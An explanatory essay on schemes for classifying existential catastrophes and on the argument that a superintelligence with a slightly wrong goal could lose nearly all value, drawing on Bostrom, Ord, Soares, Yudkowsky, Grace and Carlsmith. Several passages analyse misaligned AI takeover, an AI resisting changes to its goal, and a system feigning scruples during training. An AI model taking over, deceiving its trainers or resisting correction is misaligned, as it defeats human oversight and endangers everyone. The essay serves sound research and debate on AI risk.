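| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects | Later events permanently ruin those prospects |

A flawed realisation is "dismally" flawed if only a small part of the possible value can be realised, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly put this right. It has two forms. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. In an ephemeral realisation, humanity makes a good start that is bound to decay, for example because competition among machine intelligences wears away everything else. The whimper of 2002 has become a subclass, and is no longer classified by how fast it happens.

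Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and in a footnote he defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. In another footnote, he says that a civilisation of superintelligent machines could count as technologically mature. By these definitions, if a paperclip maximiser killed every human and spread across the galaxies, humanity would still have reached technological maturity but would be wasting it, so the outcome would be a flawed realisation. Bostrom's closest example is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, so that the future is rich and capable but nobody is there to experience it.

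A weaker machine could still cause human extinction in this sense. It might kill everyone, as a stronger one might, but then break down within a few years because it can't run power stations and chip factories without people. No intelligent life would be left, and none would have reached maturity.

In the 2013 scheme, a future's class depends more on where it is heading than on its early years. Bostrom calculates that a civilisation starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually have, so nearly all the value would come late in its history. An AI that treated people well for its first thousand years and then began making squiggles would belong in the same class as one that made them from the start.

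Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a matter of fact, but identifying a flawed realisation requires judging what is valuable. Bostrom illustrates this with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best of all but was dismally flawed, so the danger exists even if machines do what they are told.

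*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) offers a simpler scheme, based on what becomes locked in. It distinguishes extinction, where no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, where humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The paperclip maximiser falls under extinction, as most readers would expect. If the machine spared a few thousand people and kept them on an island, the outcome would instead be an unrecoverable dystopia, although the rest of the universe would be almost the same.

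### Seven bins

Apart from the families of 2009, these schemes cover only disasters. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that there could also be events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested calling such an event an "existential eucatastrophe". In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, set out a scale that covers both, from the best futures to the worst. Its seven bins all refer to the reachable universe, up to the borders of any advanced alien civilisation that defends its territory.

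- **Strong Utopia:** the future realises at least 95 per cent of its potential value.
- **Weak Utopia:** it loses 5 per cent or more, but is at least as good as a universe full of computers running glorious, merely human civilisations, where people are much better able to realise their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
- **Pretty Good:** it is worse than that, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022.
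- **Conscious Meh:** it is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious Meh:** its value lies in the same range, but it contains little or no conscious experience. Squiggles belong here.
- **Weak Dystopia:** it is worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia.
- **Strong Dystopia:** it is about as bad as physics allows.

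Soares then gave odds for four scenarios. In the first, humanity solves every problem of aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want. In the second, people somehow never develop advanced AI and never radically increase their own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence turns up tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, humans build and deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what people would ideally want.

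Dividing each number by the total for its scenario turns the odds into percentages. The aliens' odds add up to 92, so the 40 for Pretty Good becomes 40/92, or 43 per cent. The misaligned AI's odds are 1 to 9, or 10 and 90 per cent.

| Bin | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with aligned superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 (about 100%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
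| Weak Utopia | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | ~0 | 7 (21%) | 40 (43%) | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
| Unconscious Meh | ~0 | 14 (42%) | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) |
| Weak Dystopia | ~0 | 1 (3%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

Here "~0" means more than zero but less than half a per cent. The numbers are the opinion of one pessimistic researcher, Soares, who calls them "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and says that no quantitative model produced them.

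Soares's forecast for humans without superintelligence looks poor mainly because he gives them only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of the reachable universe. He gives a 50 per cent chance that aliens take it and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. If humans do keep control, his odds are 10 for Strong Utopia and 50 for Weak Utopia out of a total of 73, which makes the chance of some kind of utopia 82 per cent. Most of the 42 per cent for Unconscious Meh comes from the cases where aliens or their AI take control.

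In the misaligned AI column, the split between the two Mehs depends on a theory of consciousness. Soares thinks that human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolution and that AI systems are unlikely to share it. He is about 90 per cent confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. If consciousness turned out to be very common, he could imagine more cases in which misaligned AI produced good outcomes. Someone with a different view of consciousness could accept the rest of his views on AI and still fill in the column quite differently. His broader claim, that misaligned AI almost never does better than Meh, rests on comparing how evolution and AI training produce values.

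The bins measure value across the whole reachable universe, which gives odd results for small, happy worlds. If value adds up across lives, a comfortable future in which humanity never leaves Earth is only a Meh. It could arguably even go in Unconscious Meh, alongside the squiggles, because it contains very little experience for a universe of that size. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive would put those two futures in separate bins.

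### All or nothing, or a wide middle

In Soares's table, aligned superintelligence achieves nearly everything and misaligned superintelligence achieves almost nothing. If all likely futures were divided this sharply, setting priorities would be simple. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so it works best when they are about equally good.

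*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the assumption behind this Dichotomy. It holds that the future is very likely to have either almost no value or very high value, and that nothing we do can move it anywhere else. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

Bostrom suggests that the possible futures divide sharply because many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. A civilisation that had achieved 1 per cent of what it could would then be well on its way to 90 per cent. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. The future would then depend on the dictator's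 tastes, and could be anywhere from wonderful to terrible.

Another argument is that selfish wants are soon satisfied. Someone who owned a galaxy would run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak desire to do good would then determine almost all of their spending. But some selfish wants have no natural limit. A person might want to collect star systems, or compete with others to be the richest. People who spend on their ideals may also have mistaken ideals, and fill their galaxies with temples to a god.

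The most intuitive argument for Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Hardly anyone would exchange this for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If total value levels off as happy lives accumulate, common-sense utopia may be close to the maximum, and most futures in which we survive and prosper would be about equally good. The paper grants that this idea is intuitive but doesn't accept it as strong support for Dichotomy. One general objection is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If half went to people who used them superbly and half to people who wasted them, the future could easily be neither excellent nor worthless.

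In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a wide range of outcomes lies between catastrophe and the best future we could achieve. He separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. He puts our chance of surviving at more than 80 per cent, but expects the future that follows to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve.

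He and Fin Moorhouse support the low figure with a list of mistakes that could spoil even a rich and free society. People might own digital minds as property, or create digital voters so fast that they outnumbered everyone else. They might fill the galaxies with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or reject blissful machines when only happiness matters. They might let whoever reached a star first keep it. If value behaves like a product of several factors, one such mistake can wipe out the value of everything the society gets right. The argument doesn't require knowing which of these choices are mistakes. Opposite choices can't both be mistakes, but one side of each dispute has to be wrong, and the society may follow it.

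How persuasive this is depends on what "10 per cent as good" means. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by gambles, so a future has a tenth of the value of the best future if it is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction soon. If common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth, we should hope for that gamble rather than for the certainty of common-sense utopia. They admit that their view doesn't seem intuitively obvious even when the odds are 60–40 in favour of the best future, and they point out that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to impose it on others. Someone who is sure they wouldn't even hope for it has reason to think the middle is narrower than MacAskill says.

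### What a cut in takeover risk is worth

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 units and an AI takeover is worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, there are no other threats, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would make a future without a takeover ten percentage points more likely. This adds 0.10 × 90 = 9 units of expected value if such futures are worth 90 units on average, but only 1 unit if they are worth 10.

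Another measure might leave the risk at 20 per cent but make the futures without a takeover 2 units better, perhaps through wiser laws about digital minds. It would gain 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 units. The safety measure is more than five times as valuable if those futures were already worth 90 units, but less valuable if they were worth 10.

The gain from reducing the risk also depends on the value of the future after a takeover. If the machines' future were worth 5 units instead of 0, and ours 10, halving the risk would gain only 0.10 × (10 − 5) = 0.5 units. These sums leave out the eight billion people whom a takeover might kill, so on a person-affecting view, valuing the machines' future more highly would hardly change the case for safety.

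MacAskill also compares the gains from completely solving each problem. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and surviving futures would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, eliminating every threat to survival would gain 20 per cent of 10, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future perfect would gain 80 per cent of 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do than it appears, because nobody knows how to make the future perfect. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

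A measure can also reduce existential risk but make the future worse if civilisation survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes governments that could remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. This would lower the expected value from 99 to 95 per cent of what a safe and free civilisation would be worth, but governments following maxipok would still do it.

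This is a good argument against maxipok as a strict principle, though Bostrom only called it a rule of thumb. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper's case, objected that the two need separate treatment, since the rule could be valuable even if the principle is false. The rule is least reliable for measures that increase safety by concentrating power, which include some proposals for preventing an AI takeover.

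### Five cases

The table places five futures in each scheme. In the first, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and takes the reachable universe. In the second, a misaligned AI takes everything but keeps people alive and comfortable, much as we conserve giant pandas. In the third, competition slowly wears away whatever is worth having. The fourth is a false utopia, which looks desirable but has irreversibly lost things essential to flourishing. In the fifth, minds very unlike ours have replaced humans and live splendid lives.

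| Future | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2009 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Bang or shriek | Extinction | Flawed realisation | Extinction | Unconscious Meh |
| Humans kept alive without power | Shriek, or crunch if the AI is limited | Posthumanity, or plateau if only humans count | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia | Either Meh |
| Slow value erosion | Whimper | Posthumanity | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia | Either Meh |
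| False utopia | Shriek, or crunch if technology stops | Posthumanity or plateau | Flawed realisation or permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia, if little value is left | Conscious Meh or Pretty Good, perhaps higher |
| Strange but flourishing successors | No catastrophe | Posthumanity, or extinction if they are no continuation of us | No catastrophe | Extinction by its wording | Pretty Good or better |

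Several of these placements are open to argument, because the schemes' inventors did not have these exact cases in mind. The schemes differ most on the paperclip future. Ord classes it as an extinction, like an asteroid strike that kills everyone, while Bostrom's 2013 scheme puts it with a future in which people live on under a machine that wastes the stars. Ord's scheme is more useful for someone who wants to know how many people die, and Bostrom's for someone who wants to know what becomes of the galaxies.

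Slow erosion has its own class only in the 2002 scheme, the only one of the five that uses speed to classify disasters. That class is useful for planning, since a slow decline calls for different precautions from a sudden attack, but it doesn't measure how much is lost. The classification of the false utopia varies most, because it depends on which essential things are missing and how much they were worth, so two people could agree on every fact about such a world and still classify it differently.

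The successors are the only case that some schemes count as a catastrophe and others as a success. Ord's wording makes any world without humans an extinction, but his classes are meant for futures in which our potential has been lost, and flourishing successors might fulfill that potential. No classification can settle whether they would, because the answer depends on what we would want from minds that replaced us.

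## Why a slightly wrong goal might lose nearly everything of value

Soares expects that misaligned superintelligence will almost never do better than Meh. This needs little argument for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because that goal includes nothing people care about. It is harder to judge for a system whose goal contains most of what people value. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that such a system could easily produce almost none of the value, rather than most of it.

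### The claim and its premises

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. Yudkowsky left most of the argument to his earlier posts, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Human values have many parts, such as happiness, friendship, discovery, freedom and variety.
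2. Some parts are essential, so a future without one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the others.
3. The AI's goal omits an essential part or gets it badly wrong.
4. A powerful optimiser pushes whatever its goal omits to an extreme.
5. Nothing pulls it back.

In the best-known example, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of our values but doesn't get bored of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can, then replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Each moment might be better than the best moment of anyone's life so far, but Yudkowsky thinks the future as a whole would be worth nothing.

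Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. Another mind might value everything people value except conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. He claims there is more than one value whose omission alone would make the future nearly worthless, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

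He argues that a future that lost its value would not regain it on its own, because valuable things come about when someone who values them acts to create them. People in a dull routine get restless and change it. A mind without boredom would never get restless, and if it controlled everything, nobody else could change the routine.

The premise about essential parts is a moral claim, and some people reject it. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would consider the endless perfect moment close to ideal.

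### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how an optimiser treats whatever its goal omits. The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. People's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states *s* that satisfy a constraint C(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy for U that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. The robot then increases the proxy as far as it can.

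If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts, so it would not have settled yet.

This isn't always a disaster. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14, which is about 30 per cent below the best.

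The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like:

- For every level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.
- At least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on *u*.

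When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually lowers utility to *u* or below, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. This assumes that the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it covers. If the first condition fails, the general guarantee no longer holds.

A small example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, meets the first condition. Suppose that *x* + *y* can't exceed 0, that utility is 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, and that the proxy is *x* alone. Each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit lost removes more.

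| *x* (in the proxy) | *y* (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| 5 | −5 | about −30 |
| 10 | −10 | about −1,022 |

At first the robot raises utility from −2.25 to 0, the highest level possible, so anyone watching would think the proxy was a good one. But the robot continues past that point, and the losses soon far exceed the early gain. If *y* could not go below −2, utility would never fall below −2.25, where it started.

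Variety and consciousness can't fall below zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a future without boredom is worthless. The model gives good reason to expect an omitted attribute to fall to its minimum, but how much value is lost as a result depends on how the parts of value combine.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose ten things matter equally, and each can range from absent (0) to fully achieved (1). The value of the future could be their product or their average.

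| How the ten factors turn out | Value if they multiply | Value if they add |
|---|---|---|
| Each half achieved | 0.1% | 50% |
| One lost, nine fully achieved | 0% | 90% |
| Each 95% achieved | 60% | 95% |

The 0.1 per cent is ten factors of ½ multiplied together. In the boredom example, Yudkowsky treats variety as one of the factors being multiplied, so a future with no variety has no value, however much joy it contains. If the parts are added instead, the same future keeps the full value of its joy and loses only what variety would have contributed.

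MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse favour multiplying the factors that make a future valuable, which is part of their case that most futures will be mediocre. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) includes a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but with five factors the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth about 0.48 or more.

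The low average depends partly on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be better than average at dividing up the galaxies. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth one-sixth, more than five times the average with independent factors.

The paper also compares the future to a person's life. Someone who has good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression may have a level of well-being much closer to a typical person's than to that of the most fortunate people. This is good evidence that the parts of a good life depend on one another, but few people would call that person's life worthless, so it isn't evidence that losing one part reduces the value to nothing. Human value may lie somewhere between the two columns of the table, with a few factors that are essential,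 such as consciousness, and many others that people would badly miss but could do without.

Good futures could be likely even if they are rare among the possible ones. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few.

### Would boredom come back by itself?

One objection to the boredom example is that trying new things is useful for almost any goal. A mind that never explored would miss better ways of getting what it wanted, so a superintelligence should have something like boredom even if nobody designed it to.

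Yudkowsky anticipated this and replied that most goal-driven agents would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. The textbook model is a row of slot machines whose average payouts are fixed but unknown. An efficient player uses the worse machines a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of total plays. If a million plays include 1,000 on the worse machines, a trillion include about 2,000, so the share of plays spent exploring falls from one in a thousand to one in 500 million.

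An agent with rivals, or one that kept discovering new physics, would have reason to explore for much longer than an agent choosing among slot machines whose odds never change. But it would be looking for new means to the same end, and could still use what it learned to make millions of identical paperclips.

The objection is stronger as a point about training. Evolution presumably gave humans boredom because it was useful, and people came to want novelty for its own sake. An AI rewarded for exploring might do the same. That wouldn't guarantee the kind of novelty people care about. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but a universe spent printing them would still be dull. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that any smart AI would inevitably value novelty in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

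Exploration therefore weakens the boredom example but does not refute it. It also does not address the example of a mind that makes discoveries without experiencing them, because such a mind could explore without limit and still not experience anything it found.

### Faces without noses

The 2009 essay gives little support for the third premise, that an AI's goal will omit something essential. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges this premise with a comparison to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal human face, so faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009,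 and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning changed the method.

A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to miss one entirely. If total value is the product of several factors, missing one entirely leaves nothing, but achieving 95 per cent of each of ten factors still leaves about 60 per cent of the value. With a hundred such factors, only about 0.6 per cent would remain, and nobody knows how many essential factors there are.

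*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some error in the learned goal is certain, because a model may be unable to represent the intended goal exactly, it learns from limited data, and training rarely finds the best model available. But Grace already accepts that the learned goal will differ from the intended one, and asks whether the difference will be small enough. She also accepts that it could be very large if training produced a system that only pretended to have the intended goal.

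A better reply is that image generators aim for typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the option with the highest score, so a mistake about one very unusual option can matter more than accuracy about all the others. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by a team at Dovetail Research including Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino, gives the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible states. The AI agrees with its developers about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A sufficiently powerful optimiser with these values will cause the crash.

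For worlds with a continuous range of states, the team proved that a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows disagreement on a small fraction of states. They took the human value function and added a very narrow spike in value at the worst possible state. The altered function agrees with the original almost everywhere, but maximising it leads to the worst state.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the team's informal account, acknowledges that such a spike isn't particularly natural. The theorem shows that catastrophic goals exist close to human values, but not how often training would produce one. The team adds that the worst cases disappear if the two functions are close everywhere. Suppose the AI's score for a state never differs from ours by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can then underrate our favourite state by at most 0.05 and overrate its own favourite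 by at most 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than ours by our standards. The team doubts that anyone could guarantee closeness everywhere, because a tiny local error is enough to break it.

There is also more room for error if our values are undemanding enough that many different futures would satisfy us. In a finite world, optimisation is certain to end in the worst outcome only if the AI misjudges every state that people consider perfect and also overrates a bad one. If 99 out of 1,000 states were perfect, the AI would have to misjudge at least 100 states.

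A goal can also include everything that matters but trade those things off badly against each other. The team's example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it is too willing to trade satisfaction for meals, the plan it ranks highest may be to serve as many terrible meals as the budget allows.

How much value is lost depends on the kind of error. Suppose we divide one unit of resources between *a* and *b*, and the value is 4*ab*, which peaks at 1 when each gets half. An AI that also treats both as essential, but cares slightly too much about *a*, might choose 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps 96 per cent of the value. An AI that has not learned that both are essential, and instead treats them as interchangeable, might maximise *a* + 1.01*b*. It would put everything into *b* and leave nothing of value, even though it weights the two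 almost equally.

It is an empirical question whether current training methods teach systems which things are essential, and the success of image generators is only indirect evidence.

### If small differences are fatal, so are other people

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument to humans. He first generalises it using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Among everyday options, a slightly wrong goal and the right one usually lead to similar choices. A very powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, most of them unlike anything in ordinary life, and the two goals may rank these in nearly unrelated ways. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is usually worthless.

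This reasoning applies to people as well as machines, because people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with an optimal experience repeated forever, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. If they still held these views after careful reflection, a future they controlled would, by Yudkowsky's standards, be about as bad as one full of paperclips.

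Carlsmith borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track through the middle of the network, so it doesn't matter which train you take there, but later they split and end up far apart. Similarly, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they agree much less about what to do with a galaxy.

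Grace said that she couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Carlsmith's best candidate is the difference between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They would agree about most famines and hospitals, but with control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. However, this example also supports Grace, because the negative view gives happiness no weight at all, so it leaves out a whole value instead of getting one slightly wrong.

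Defenders of fragility could reply that people would agree much more if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Defenders could also point out that humans, unlike AI systems, share genes, a type of brain and similar upbringings. This is true and probably important, but the general argument doesn't include a threshold for how similar two sets of values have to be. If the threshold is low enough for other humans to meet, some imperfectly aligned AI systems might meet it too. Grace similarly describes human values as a region rather than a point, and suggests that handing the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region might be no worse than handing it to another person.

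Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you couldn't trust even yourself after a good book had slightly changed your mind. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this, and Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create far better futures than a paperclip maximizer would. The objection shows that the simple version of the fragility argument, in which any small difference in values is fatal, implies more than almost anyone believes, but it doesn't refute fragility itself.

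People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them can rearrange the whole universe. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem is therefore partly about the balance of power. He warns against taking too much comfort from this. A world divided between AI systems that want staples and AI systems that want drawing pins would have a balance of power, but people might have no share in it.

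### Goals that stop short

The conclusion depends most on the premises that the AI's goal gets something essential badly wrong and that a powerful agent pursues this fixed goal very hard while nobody corrects it. The premise that human values have many parts is much less controversial, but by itself it gives little reason to expect a large loss of value.

An AI might have a goal that doesn't require controlling the universe, such as one that ends with its current task. Grace also doubts that companies will want pure maximisers. A thermostat could, in principle, keep getting better at holding a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, to the point of funding research and running large mining operations, but customers would want it to stop well before that.

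An AI might also need only modest resources to satisfy its goal almost fully. Suppose it could get 99 per cent of what it wanted from one solar system. It would still have some reason to take the rest of the galaxy for the last 1 per cent, especially if this were easy and safe. But a small risk of losing what it already had could outweigh that reason, as could a weak preference for leaving other beings alone. If it left them alone, its mistaken values would spoil one solar system rather than the whole future.

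In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants that optimising slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would leave a world with roughly no value, but argues that developers don't have to build systems with such goals. They could aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its reasons for refusing are strange by human standards. This leaves more room for error, because the refusals only have to work in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. He compares this to image recognition, where models can be reliable enough for everyday use even though specially altered pictures can fool them in ways that wouldn't fool a person.

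Carlsmith admits that this may fail. A system with even some long-term goals could look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples didn't rule out, or pretend to have scruples during training. Strange motives would also make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. His proposal doesn't need perfect values, but it still requires good behaviour in situations nobody has been able to test.

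Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that an incomplete goal can still have good results if people keep correcting it. In their model, people give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes for which a given amount of resources would currently do the most good. Each step then improves things until the attributes are close to balance, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The robot must also let people change its goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect a capable agent to resist this.

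## Strange futures that are good and familiar ones that are not

A future can be good or bad whether or not it would look familiar to us. If an AI with the wrong goals took over, the result would probably look bizarre, with machinery around every star and no cities anywhere, but a wonderful future might look just as bizarre.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **We would recognise it** | Free, happy people on a restored Earth | A false utopia |
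| **We would not recognise it** | A flourishing civilisation of unfamiliar minds | A universe of molecular squiggles |

Someone who trusted familiar futures and feared strange ones would judge the happy people and the squiggles correctly, but would also welcome the false utopia and might fight to prevent the unfamiliar civilisation.

### Futures that only look good

Bostrom introduced the false utopia in 2003, immediately after his example of the paperclip factories, as a subtler result of a mistake in designing a superintelligence. In a false utopia, the loss of things essential to flourishing has to be irreversible, because people who could notice the mistake and undo it would have lost those things for only a few decades.

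The best-known fictional candidate is *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella by Iceman. Its AI ruler, CelestAI, has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI copies human minds into a virtual world based on *My Little Pony*, gives each person a pony's body, and creates friends for them. These friends are people too, with as much moral worth as anyone from Earth, but CelestAI designed them to be good company for someone else.

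Iceman wrote *Friendship Is Optimal* as a horror story, though many readers have wanted to live in the world its AI, CelestAI, creates. That world comes close to a real utopia if satisfying lives are all that matters, but it is a false one if people also need to govern themselves or have friends who weren't built to like them. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle this, because it leaves open which things are essential. Iceman has since withdrawn the story as a forecast, arguing that language models work nothing like CelestAI and learn human values from text.

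Bostrom suggested that we could ask a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories and more intelligence and had thought about it for a very long time. Yudkowsky developed a similar idea, coherent extrapolated volition, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. It gives more weight to wishes that people would come to agree on than to those they would come to disagree on more.

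A future that people would reject today can still be good by their extrapolated values. Aristotle defended slavery and would have found a world without it disordered. If he would have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it, abolition was good by his extrapolated values, even though it would have looked wrong to him at first. This test is hard to apply because nobody knows how to compute what people would want after hearing such arguments, and they might still disagree.

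### Soares's ranking

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares says he expects the best future to look "unrecognizably alien". He hopes that people will befriend and become new kinds of minds, and he thinks that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones. He also wants our descendants to have values that would baffle us. People sometimes think he wants to keep the future human, which is almost the reverse of his view.

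In a footnote, Soares adds that some people exaggerate how unimaginable the future must be. Unlike an ancient Roman, a person today who saw computers wrapped around black holes might work out that they were running minds and that the minds were having fun. Seeing why a particular activity was fun would be harder. He doesn't expect to understand the jokes of his niece's generation without help, let alone a posthuman's pleasures.

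What he fears is that misaligned AI will produce nothing of the kind. He expects it to kill everyone and do something boring with the universe. To explain why, he ranks four possible shapers of the future from best to worst:

1. a superintelligence aligned with what people would ideally want;
2. humans who never build superintelligence or greatly increase their own intelligence;
3. a randomly chosen species of evolved aliens, acting on its own extrapolated values;
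4. a misaligned AI built by humans.

He guesses that a large part of the value disappears at each step down.

Soares ranks aligned superintelligence above unaided humans because deciding what the future should be like is difficult, and human minds can hold fewer than ten things in working memory. People left to themselves might eventually do much of what a superintelligence would have done, "but the long way", if dissatisfied groups could leave and try other ways of living. Otherwise, he thinks, a civilisation could easily get stuck in a bad state.

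The second place assumes that neither aliens nor their AI take over, though Soares thinks it likely that one of them would. He argues for expecting aliens on the grounds that we seem to have arisen early in the history of the universe. If life evolves easily, any young species should find itself early, because expanding civilisations will eventually use up all the resources and no new species will arise after that. But intelligent life could have evolved on Earth perhaps 100 million years sooner. If aliens within 100 million light-years had started that much earlier and spread at nearly the speed of light, they would already be here. The nearest are therefore probably further away, and Soares estimates that the fate of the stars within about 250 million light-years depends on what we do. He calls his argument for expecting aliens weak-to-moderate evidence.

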